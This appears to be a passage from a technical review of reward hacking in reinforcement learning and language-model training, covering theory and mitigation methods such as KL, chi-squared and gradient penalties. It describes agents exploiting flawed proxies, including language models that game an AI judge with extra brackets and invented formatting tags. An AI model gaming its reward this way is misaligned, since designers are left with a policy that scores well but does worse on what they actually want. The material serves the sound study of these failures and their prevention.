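This definition is very strict. A single misranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never move from one of those policies to the other. It also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They regard the theorem as a reason to limit optimisation or the available policies, not as a prediction that every proxy will cause harm. (A later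 definition instead uses the correlation between proxy and true reward.)

### Sudden drops in more capable agents

A policy that the proxy misranks does no harm as long as the agent cannot find it. In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt wrote flawed proxies by hand for several simulated environments and tested what happens as agents become more capable. Skalse and colleagues count reward hacking in five of that study's nine settings.

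The proxies had three kinds of flaw. Some included the right quantities but gave them the wrong weights. Others used a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as average speed in place of average commuting time. The rest measured the right thing over too small an area or too short a period.

Pan's group varied the size of the agent's network, how finely it could control its actions, how accurately it observed its surroundings and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In a traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, a larger network learned to hold cars on a slip road indefinitely so that traffic on the motorway kept moving quickly.

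In some cases the true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold, because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. A designer who had tested only weaker agents would have had little warning. Pan's group therefore proposed monitoring agents for anomalous behaviour and offered some basic detectors.

Skalse and colleagues describe a similar surprise with a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah. With better optimisation, the robot learned to cartwheel, which worked so much better than its earlier gaits that it broke the simulator.

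More capable agents do not always over-optimise more. In their 2022 language-model experiments, Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy's performance peaked at nearly the same divergence as a smaller one's. But a penalty weight that worked for a weak agent may not work for a stronger one, which can find behaviour the weak one never tried.

### The geometry of rising and falling

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why true reward so often rises before it falls. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

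$$\eta^\pi(s, a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of its occupancy measure times the reward, so return is a linear function of the occupancy measure. The occupancy measures of all policies form a region with flat sides, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Any reward corresponds to a direction across this region, and training on the reward moves the policy's occupancy measure as far in that direction as the sides allow.

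The simplest two-dimensional case is a single choice between three actions. For example, the CoastRunners boat at the mouth of the lagoon can stay on the course, turn into the lagoon or stop. Its possible policies form a triangle, with "always stop" at the bottom corner, "always stay on the course" at the top left and "always turn in" at the top right. A policy that chooses at random is inside the triangle.

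| Action | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the course | 4 | 5 |
| Turn into the lagoon | 5 | 2 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

The agent starts at the centre of the triangle, where it chooses each action a third of the time. Its proxy reward is 3 and its true reward is 2.33. The proxy reward increases fastest upwards and slightly to the right. The true reward increases fastest upwards and to the left, about 47 degrees from the proxy's direction. Since this angle is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction raises both rewards.

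This continues until the agent reaches the top side of the triangle, where it never stops the boat. It stays on the course with probability 4/9 and turns in with probability 5/9. There the proxy is 4.56 and the true reward is 3.33. The agent cannot go any higher, so it can increase the proxy only by sliding right along the side towards the lagoon. At the corner the proxy reaches 5, but the true reward has fallen to 2, below its starting value.

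So the agent first gives up an action that both rewards rate badly, and then trades a good action for one that only the proxy rates highly. In larger problems, training can hit many sides and turn at each one. After each turn, the proxy rises more slowly for the same change in the policy, and the true reward is more likely to fall. A small difference between proxies can also lead training to a different corner, which may explain some sudden drops.

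Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the pattern is in gridworlds, a cliff-walking task, randomly generated environments and branching trees. In each environment they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 results. Since the rewards were random, this figure is not an estimate of how often a designed reward will fail.

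### Stopping at the right turn

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping early. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$. Training should stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{\hat J(\pi_{i+1}) - \hat J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert \hat R \rVert.$$

The left side is how much the next step would raise the proxy for each unit of distance it moves the occupancy measure. $\lVert \hat R \rVert$ is the proxy's fastest possible rate of increase within the region. (The paper's pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round.)

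In the boat example, the proxy rises at its full rate until the agent reaches the top of the triangle, and at 19 per cent of that rate afterwards. The sine of 11 degrees is about 0.19, so the rule stops training at the side if the bound is above 11 degrees and no more than 90. The true reward is then 3.33, the highest on this path, although always staying on the course would earn 5.

If the bound is correct, the true reward cannot fall before training stops. When the proxy's rate of increase never rises during training, the rule also gives the best worst-case result of any stopping point on that path. If the true angle is larger than the designer assumed, the guarantee no longer holds.

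The rule prevented a fall in true reward in every experiment, but it often stopped too soon. It stops if any possible true reward within the angle would fall, even when most would go on rising. On average it lost about 10 per cent of the true reward in the random environments, where half the runs lost almost nothing, and 44 per cent in the cliff task.

In the comments on a blog post about the paper, also called *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, one reader worried that the rule would be too cautious to be useful. For example, a Mario agent rewarded for moving right might have to stop training before it learned to jump the first pit, in case the true objective was to fall in. Another commenter correctly replied that a bound on the angle can exclude such perverse objectives, though someone still has to find that bound.

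John Wentworth made a more basic objection. If a proxy is within $\varepsilon$ of the true objective everywhere, maximising it gives a result within $2\varepsilon$ of the true optimum. Wentworth thought real failures happen because a proxy stops tracking the objective altogether in unfamiliar conditions. For example, when the British paid for dead snakes, people began farming snakes. One of the paper's authors agreed that two rewards can seem close under familiar behaviour while the angle between them is large, because the angle counts all states and actions equally, however rarely the agent visits them.

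Cross and colleagues' results support the view that a proxy can fail even when it is accurate almost everywhere. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches, and one of the four possible settings causes a crash. If the proxy values the other three settings correctly but gives the crash the highest value, an agent that maximises the proxy causes the crash. They also proved that, in a continuous world, a proxy can be accurate everywhere except in an arbitrarily small region and still have its maximum at the worst possible state.

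Even a modest proxy error in a familiar state can matter. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the goal gives the agent a large reward but sends it back for a long wait without reward. If the proxy also gives a twentieth of that reward for a state on the way to the goal, the agent stays in that state forever, because the small steady reward has a higher average.

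The geometry is harder to apply to language models. Occupancy measures are difficult to estimate in large environments, and another commenter doubted that training a language model resembles moving directly through the region of occupancy measures. The account explains over-optimisation convincingly in small environments, but nobody can yet use the stopping rule as it stands on a large model.

### Rare, enormous errors

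In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether a KL penalty can make up for errors in a reward model. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the error. The answer depends largely on how common very large errors are under the reference policy.

An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Incomes and stock-market returns are often heavy-tailed. Very large values are far rarer when the error is *light-tailed*, as in a normal distribution.

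Suppose an agent behaves like the reference policy except that, with probability $10/t$, it gives a response whose error exceeds some huge number $t$. Its average proxy reward then rises by at least about 10. The table shows the KL divergence this requires when the reference policy's chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$ (heavy-tailed) and when it is $e^{-t}$ (light-tailed).

| Size of error, $t$ | Probability in new policy | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
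|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the agent can get the same gain with almost no divergence from the reference policy by hacking more rarely and more extremely. The divergence is roughly the hacked response's new probability multiplied by the logarithm of the factor by which that probability has increased. As $t$ grows, the probability shrinks much faster than the logarithm grows, so the divergence falls. With the light tail, the response becomes so improbable under the reference policy that the logarithm grows as fast as the probability shrinks, and the divergence never falls.

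In the last row, the heavy-tailed agent behaves normally 99,999 times out of 100,000, so the average true value of its responses hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed proxy reward, a policy can have arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If true value is light-tailed, such a policy's true value cannot be much higher than the reference policy's. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, a slightly misleading name because true value need not fall.

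The problem also arises without KL divergence, for example when an agent picks at random among responses that score above a threshold, as a satisficer might. If the errors in the score are independent of true value and sufficiently heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually brings no improvement, because almost every response above a very high threshold is there due to an enormous error.

Light-tailed errors are less harmful if they are independent of true value, like the normally distributed noise that Gao and colleagues considered. Kwa and colleagues proved that, with such errors, true value grows without limit as the KL penalty's weight approaches zero, provided that true value has no upper limit. Loosening the penalty is therefore safe in that case.

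A proxy can fail even when its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, if the errors are not independent of true value. Suppose true value follows a standard normal distribution, but only responses with a true value between −1 and 1 have errors, and these are normal with twice the spread. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, so choosing ever higher scores can never raise the average true value much above 1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar point by splitting the reward into a true part and a spurious part, where the effect of training depends on how the spurious part varies with true quality.

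### Tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments a language model works with) and, for Starling, another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed, for Pythia on random text and for Starling on the Llama text. Starling's results on random text were ambiguous.

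Sampling rarely finds the most extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. Using the best sequence they found in 1 per cent of responses would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, a far smaller gain for the divergence than in the heavy-tailed example.

These results are reassuring about only one kind of failure, in two fairly small models. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. The tests also measured the reward rather than its error, though a light-tailed reward usually means a light-tailed error.

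If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured would not occur. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, because responses that exploit the reward model also tend to be worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

An upper limit on the reward removes the heavy tail, and a pass-or-fail unit test has one built in. But a limit can also introduce errors. For example, a stock-trading agent whose reward is capped in both directions has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

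### Choosing a penalty's strength

Whether to use a penalty, and how much weight to give it, depends on the true objective. In a second version of the boat example, the proxy rewards are the same but the designers prefer the lagoon, valuing it at 5, the course at 3 and stopping at 0.

| Point in training | Proxy reward | True reward, original case | True reward, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
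| Top side of the triangle | 4.56 | 3.33 | 4.11 |
| Lagoon corner | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The training records are identical in the two cases. In the first, a penalty should keep the agent at the side of the triangle, but in the second, the same penalty would give up 0.89 of true reward without any benefit.

Karwowski and colleagues show exactly how a bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward could set a penalty's weight. They prove that the policy with the best worst-case true reward maximises

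$$\eta_{\parallel} - \tan(\theta)\,\eta_{\perp},$$

where $\eta_{\parallel}$ is how far its occupancy measure extends in the proxy's direction and $\eta_{\perp}$ is how far it extends sideways. The weight is 0.18 if the proxy could be wrong by 10 degrees, 1 for 45 degrees and 5.7 for 80 degrees. They suggest estimating the angle from the method and data used to learn the reward, or by asking experts to judge behaviour directly. A mistake in that estimate becomes a mistake in the weight.

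A flawed proxy also remains hackable under a stronger penalty. If the reference policy has some chance of taking every available action, the policies within any fixed KL divergence of it still include small variations in every direction, so Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies to them too. Tightening the limit can reduce how much true reward the agent can lose, but the proxy will still rank some pairs of policies in the wrong order.

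If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, tightening the limit may not help at all, because reward-hacking policies can be arbitrarily close to the reference policy. Designers should therefore check how extreme the errors can be before tuning the penalty weight. They can partly do this without the true objective by sampling rewards and searching for unusually high ones, as Kwa and colleagues did.

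## Penalties proposed to replace the KL penalty, from 2023

By 2023, OpenAI's experiments had shown the KL penalty's main weakness, which was that it did little more than stop training early. Theorists later showed that a policy can hack a heavy-tailed reward with almost no increase in KL divergence. One response was to keep the penalty but use more conservative reward estimates, for example from ensembles of reward models. Other remedies penalise hacks that a monitor has detected, or correct the reward partway through training. The proposals in this section instead replace KL divergence with other measures of when a policy has gone too far.

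### Correlated proxies

Skalse and colleagues' definition of an unhackable proxy is so strict that almost no useful proxy meets it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how designers choose proxies in practice. They picture ordinary behaviour and pick a score that correlates with what they want when agents behave that way. For example, in a simulation where a few self-driving cars regulate the traffic around them, average speed looks like a sensible reward because faster traffic means shorter journeys when people drive normally.

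A proxy reward is an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a correlation $r$ greater than zero with the true reward over the states and actions the reference policy visits. The definition does not limit how much the two rewards can differ on states and actions the reference policy never visits.

A policy optimised for such a proxy is then reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the reference policy. One example is a policy that has cars block a slip road to keep the motorway moving, because journeys take longer than with ordinary drivers. A mediocre policy that still beats the reference does not count as reward hacking. This definition is practical because designers could always have used the reference policy instead.

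The definition also leads to a guarantee. Scale the occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$ so that it adds up to 1, and measure how far it has moved from the reference policy's by the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)} - 1.$$

Let $g$ be the policy's gain in average proxy reward over the reference policy, in units of the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy, and let $G$ be the same for the true reward. In these units, the proxy equals $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. A change in occupancy can raise the average of that remainder by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. So $g \le rG + \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, which rearranges to

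$$G \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.19 if $\chi^2$ is 2. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, and the policy may be worse than the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the agent to maximise

$$\hat J(\pi) - w\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad w = \hat\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. The weaker the correlation, the heavier the penalty. The KL penalty has no such formula for its weight, though calculating $r$ takes some measurements of the true reward.

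### Occupancy instead of actions, chi-squared instead of KL

The usual KL penalty compares the actions that the trained and reference policies choose in each state. Over many steps, small changes in those actions can lead to very different states. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy reward counts the cost of the drug. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes actions close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy measures the change in glucose directly. For a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

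The choice of divergence also matters. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the states the policy visits, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. Suppose the CoastRunners boat can be in only two states, on the course or in the lagoon, and the reference policy spends 10 per cent of its time in the lagoon.

| Policy | Time in lagoon | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
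|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the lagoon | 0% | 0.105 | 0.111 |
| Seeks out the lagoon | 25% | 0.092 | 0.250 |

By KL divergence, the policy that seeks out the lagoon is the closer of the two to the reference, so it pays the smaller penalty. By chi-squared, it is more than twice as far away as the policy that avoids the lagoon. (The example compares only the penalties. With two states, any two rewards that vary at all have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1.)

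The gap widens for rarer behaviour. In the heavy-tailed example where the KL penalty failed, KL divergence fell from 1.06 to 0.0003 as the error grew from 100 to 1,000,000, while chi-squared divergence rose from about 10,000 to 100 million. A chi-squared penalty therefore prevents that failure, as long as the reward has finite variance under the reference policy. With even heavier tails, the variance is infinite and the correlation is undefined.

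Occupancy is impossible to calculate exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio by training a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the current policy's visits from the reference policy's. They tested the method in four simulations and on a language model. In the simplest simulation, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The table gives median true returns over five runs, using the best weight for each penalty.

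| Setting | No penalty | Reference policy | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −29.6 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | Same as on actions | 16.94 |

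In the insulin task, nearly all the improvement came from penalising occupancy, while in the tomato task most of it came from using chi-squared. The language model's small gain over the KL penalty was within the variation between runs, so these results give little reason to replace that penalty when training chatbots. They give more reason to replace it for agents that take many steps.

In the pandemic simulation, the chi-squared penalty made training safer but limited the improvement in true reward. A policy trained directly on the true reward scored −2.65, so the policy trained with the penalty achieved only about 11 per cent of the possible improvement over the reference policy.

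### Preparing for the worst correlated proxy

Laidlaw and colleagues' lower bound is looser than it needs to be. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy, find the one under which the current policy does worst, and train the policy against it. The worst case has an exact formula, so the agent can maximise

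$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

The main difference is the subtraction of $g^2$. The first term already accounts for the part of the policy's movement that raised the proxy, so only the rest can lower the true reward without showing in the proxy. With $r = 0.3$, $g = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 2$, the older bound allows a loss of 1.16, while the true worst case is 0.65.

However, both formulas are positive exactly when $g^2 > (1-r^2)\chi^2$. The newer method therefore ranks policies differently, but it cannot guarantee an improvement for any policy where the older one could not.

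Liu and colleagues ran both methods in the same five settings. Their method had much better worst cases, at −268 against −19,600 in traffic and −0.10 against −1.84 for the language model. The results on the true reward were mixed.

| Setting | Reference policy | Chi-squared penalty | Worst correlated proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
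| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomato watering | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

The older method won three of the five, but in the pandemic simulation it did worse than the reference policy, which counts as hacking by its own definition. Inaccurate occupancy estimates caused some of its poor worst-case results. Training the discriminator for longer improved its worst case in traffic from −19,600 to −13,500.

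The newer method also has a problem in the worst case. Liu and colleagues set the scale so that the reference policy scores zero, and all their trained policies have negative worst-case scores. The agent would therefore have done better on its training objective by staying with the reference policy. Even these scores leave out states and actions that the reference policy never visits, where the possible damage has no limit.

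The method depends heavily on the assumed correlation. Liu and colleagues tried nine values of $r$, from 0.1 to 0.9, in each of the four simulations. In 23 of the 36 combinations, the agent earned less true reward than the reference policy. No single value beat the reference in all four simulations. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value such as 0.3 or 0.4 when the correlation is unknown, but in the pandemic simulation both values gave returns of about −19, far below the reference policy's −12.01.

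Designers who know more about the true reward can narrow the worst case. In a second version, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as speed and acceleration, with unknown weights. This version had the best true return in the pandemic simulation, −9.90, and a worst case of 0.65. The true reward there also included a political cost that the proxy omitted, and the worst case fell to −0.17 once it could include that cost.

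### Bounding the reward

Another approach leaves the KL penalty in place and limits how much the agent can gain from an extreme score. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare each response $y$ with a response $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that the reference policy gave to the same prompt. Their method, Preference As Reward, passes the difference between the two scores through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0 and 1:

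$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}}))}}.$$

This reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new response to the reference response. Raising the new response's lead from 0 to 2 points adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds only 0.016. The agent therefore gains little by moving into the range where the reward model is least reliable.

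Fu and colleagues found that range by experiment. In ordinary training, responses began to get worse once the proxy reward passed about 6. The predicted probability that a response would be preferred matched an independent AI judge's verdicts fairly well, but only up to about 0.8. Bounding the reward also steadies training, because the learning algorithm uses another network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make its predictions erratic.

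They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, on two sets of dialogues. On a standard benchmark of instructions, they measured how often an AI judge preferred each model's answers to those of the starting model, adjusting for length. After one pass through the data, the model trained with the bounded reward won 70.8 per cent of comparisons, and the model trained with the ordinary reward won 0.1 per cent. The abstract reports a lead of at least 5 percentage points over competing methods, but rescaling the reward between its lowest and highest values so far scored 67.0 per cent, only 3.8 points lower.

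At each method's best checkpoint, however, the ordinary reward scored 70.5 per cent and the bounded one 69.4. Bounding the reward gave the designers much longer to stop training before the model got worse, but it did not produce a better model. The extra time is valuable when they cannot measure quality often.

The sigmoid should not be expected to do more, because it never changes which of two responses to a prompt scores higher. If the reward model gives its highest score to a bad response, that response still scores highest after bounding, and an agent trained for long enough will find it. Fu and colleagues accept that hacking is eventually unavoidable.

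### Flat regions and moving references

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the penalty on distance altogether. They argue that hacks often sit on narrow peaks of the proxy reward. For example, an AI judge might give a wrong answer full marks when it has certain brackets around it and low marks when it doesn't. Their agent maximises

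$$\hat J(\phi) - w\,\lVert \nabla_\phi \hat J(\phi) \rVert^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the policy network's parameters and $\nabla_\phi \hat J$ is the gradient, the slope of the proxy reward as those parameters change.

The slope is zero at the exact top of any smooth peak, but training moves in steps and rarely lands there. At 0.1 from the top of the narrow peak $-50x^2$, the slope is 10 and the penalty is $100w$. At the same distance from the top of the broad peak $-0.5x^2$, the slope is 0.1 and the penalty is $0.01w$. The agent can therefore stay near a broad peak with little penalty, but not near a narrow one.

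The link between flatness and accuracy depends on the assumption that true quality changes only gradually between similar responses. If it does, a proxy that gives two similar responses very different scores must be wrong about the difference. In a flat region, small changes to the policy and its responses barely change the score, so the policy rarely produces such pairs and avoids at least that kind of error. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this for continuous actions, but text is discrete. The assumption is also doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a right answer wrong.

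The same idea may explain why it helps to move the reference policy. Some researchers keep the KL penalty but replace the reference with the current policy at regular intervals, which they call a *reference reset*. In theory, this only weakens the penalty. The optimal policy under a KL penalty with weight $w$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/w}$. If that policy becomes the new reference, the next optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{2r/w}$, the same as if the weight had been halved without a reset. After $n$ periods the effective weight is $w/n$.

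Yet Ackermann and colleagues tried a range of lower weights, and none matched the results of resetting. They attribute the difference to the path training takes, because learning in small, noisy steps tends to drift towards flatter regions once the reward has stopped rising. In their runs, the gradient jumped at the start of each period, while the reward climbed quickly, and shrank after the reward levelled off. As the gradient shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses, so the next period started from a point where the reward model was more reliable. If this explanation is right, each period has to continue for some time after the reward stops rising, or the reset brings little benefit.

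Resets worked well on summaries of Reddit posts, as judged by a larger reward model. Summaries from a model with 1 billion parameters beat the human-written ones 78.1 per cent of the time, compared with 62.2 per cent under a fixed reference. Three of the four models tested improved, and the fourth stayed about the same.

Penalising the gradient directly usually did better than resets. The table shows the trained models' win rates against reference answers in instruction following, and their accuracy on school mathematics problems when a small AI judge supplied the reward.

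| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the models learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags. When a program checked the answers instead, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1 to 44.2 per cent, while the gradient penalty raised it to 56.2 per cent. The gradient penalty increased the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the training responses.

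A proxy can also be wrong over a broad, flat region, where the penalty might encourage hacking, though Ackermann and colleagues did not see this happen. The drift towards lists and longer summaries that reward-model ensembles failed to prevent may be an example of this kind of error, because a score that rises gently with length has no narrow peak to avoid.

### Rejecting updates that the agent's current estimates rate as harmful

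A distance penalty discourages good changes along with bad ones. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) replaces the penalty with a check that the agent makes on each piece of experience before learning from it. The method draws on an older idea from AI safety theory, that an agent should use its current goals to judge any proposed change to them.

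The agent begins with some experience that contains no hacking. From this it learns a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action, and a value function, which predicts the discounted return from then on. Whenever a new reward differs enough from the prediction, the agent makes two copies of itself. One trains for a while on its stored experience plus the new item, and the other trains for equally long without it. The agent then simulates $n$ steps of each copy's behaviour and scores them with its present estimates:

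$$\hat r_0 + \gamma\,\hat r_1 + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1}\,\hat r_{n-1} + \gamma^n\,\hat v,$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the reward that the reward model predicts for step $t$, and $\hat v$ is the value function's estimate of the return from step $n$ onwards.

If the copy that learned from the new item scores lower, the agent discards the item and restarts the episode.

In one test world, the agent is supposed to push a box upwards, but a tile at the bottom gives a spurious 5 points. When the agent first steps on the tile, it predicts that learning from the reward would make it keep returning there, moving the box down. Its reward model comes from a version of the world without the tile and still gives higher scores for moving the box up, so the predicted behaviour scores badly and the agent rejects the experience. In another version, where collecting the 5 points does not interfere with pushing the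 box, the agent accepts the reward and learns to do both.

The copies have to train for many steps because a single step hardly changes the policy, and by the time the agent's behaviour does change, its value estimates already favour the hack.

If the scores are always within $\varepsilon$ of the true return, learning from an accepted item makes the forecast policy at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than it would otherwise be. The agent also never rejects an item that would improve it by more than $2\varepsilon$. The guarantee covers one item at a time, so small losses could still add up over thousands of items.

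Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four gridworlds and on three simulated robots with deliberately faulty rewards, such as a hidden button worth 50 points. In all seven tasks, it performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents exploited the faults. Training the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. But a simpler agent that froze its initial reward model and skipped the checks did equally well in five of the seven tasks. The checks mattered only in the other two, where the initial reward model contained errors.

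They also tested whether a distance penalty could have worked in the four gridworlds. Suppose the safe starting policy earns a proxy return of 10, the best honest policy earns 14 at a distance of 2, and the hacking policy earns 30 at a distance of 3. The honest policy beats the starting one only if the penalty's weight is below 2, and beats the hacking one only if the weight is above 16, so no weight does both. With mostly greedy policies and a chi-squared penalty, a suitable weight existed for 60 per cent of runs in the box world, 40 and 30 per cent in two others, and none in the fourth. This is evidence against relying on distance alone, but the test compared only three policies, and a penalty might have led the agent to a fourth policy.

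The method's weak point is its starting data. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected this data in versions where the hack was impossible, which requires knowing what the hack is. For the robots, random behaviour was enough, because they were unlikely to trigger the faulty rewards by accident. Opryshko and colleagues say that the method would not stop the CoastRunners agent if its reward model had learned to value the targets along the route. Circling the lagoon would then score well by the agent's own estimates.

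### Limiting selection at the time of use

Designers can also leave the model as it is and limit how strongly the proxy influences the choice among its outputs. Best-of-$n$ sampling always picks the response with the highest score. *Soft best-of-n* draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and picks response $y_i$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta r(x, y_i)}$. If three responses score 1, 2 and 5, it picks the last one a third of the time when $\beta = 0$, 74 per cent of the time when $\beta = 0.5$ and 94 per cent of the time when $\beta = 1$. As $n$ grows, the results approach those of the best policy under a KL penalty with weight $1/\beta$. Soft best-of-n is therefore another way to apply the KL penalty, and designers can change its strength without retraining.

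Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, add a second setting, $\alpha$, for how much to trust the reference policy's own confidence. They aim to sample from

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Raising $\alpha$ above 1 favours responses that are likely under the reference policy. Wang and colleagues choose both settings to maximise the true reward on a small set of examples with known answers. HedgeTune, an earlier method, does essentially the same with $\alpha$ fixed at 1.

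They tried this on multiple-choice science questions, using an image-and-text model that was right 63.4 per cent of the time and an artificial proxy whose accuracy they could control. They chose the settings on 200 questions and tested them on the other 4,041. The chosen settings gave most weight to the proxy when it was accurate, and more weight to the model's own confidence as the proxy got worse. When the proxy was right less than about 40 per cent of the time, roughly the rate for guessing, the best $\beta$ was negative, because an answer the proxy favoured was then more likely to be wrong.

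Wang and colleagues also combined the confidence of four small language models on school mathematics problems, again choosing the weights on 200 examples. They generated up to 200 candidate answers with the weakest model and took the one with the highest combined score. This raised accuracy from 43.7 to 62.8 per cent, compared with 59.4 for the best version of ordinary best-of-$n$. With candidates from the strongest model, accuracy rose only from 81.5 to 84.3 per cent, and ordinary best-of-$n$ did slightly better. Generating many candidates for every question also takes a lot of computation.

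### Which methods used the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues chose their penalty weights using the true return. Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best strength of each penalty and, in the instruction tests, decided when to stop training using win rates from the same AI judge that graded the results. Wang and colleagues' method explicitly uses the correct answers. The competing KL penalties had the same help, so the comparisons between methods are still informative. But the scores show what each method can do when someone can measure the true objective, at least on a sample.

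Liu and colleagues instead chose $r$ by the worst-case return, which does not require the true reward. For insulin, this led them to choose 0.9, although 0.8 gave a much better true return. Fu and colleagues adjusted their training settings until the proxy reward rose steadily, but they used judged win rates to compare possible curves before recommending the sigmoid. Opryshko and colleagues' agent never receives the true reward, although the hack-free gridworlds helped it indirectly.

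| Method | Information needed | Settings tested | Best result | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Reference policy; correlation or tuned weight | Four simulations, one language model | Insulin: −47.6 thousand, against −73.4 for KL on actions | Poor occupancy estimates; did worse than the reference in a later pandemic test |
| Worst correlated proxy | Reference policy; correlation | The same five | Pandemic: −11.01, against −12.84 for the chi-squared penalty | Worse than the reference at most assumed correlations |
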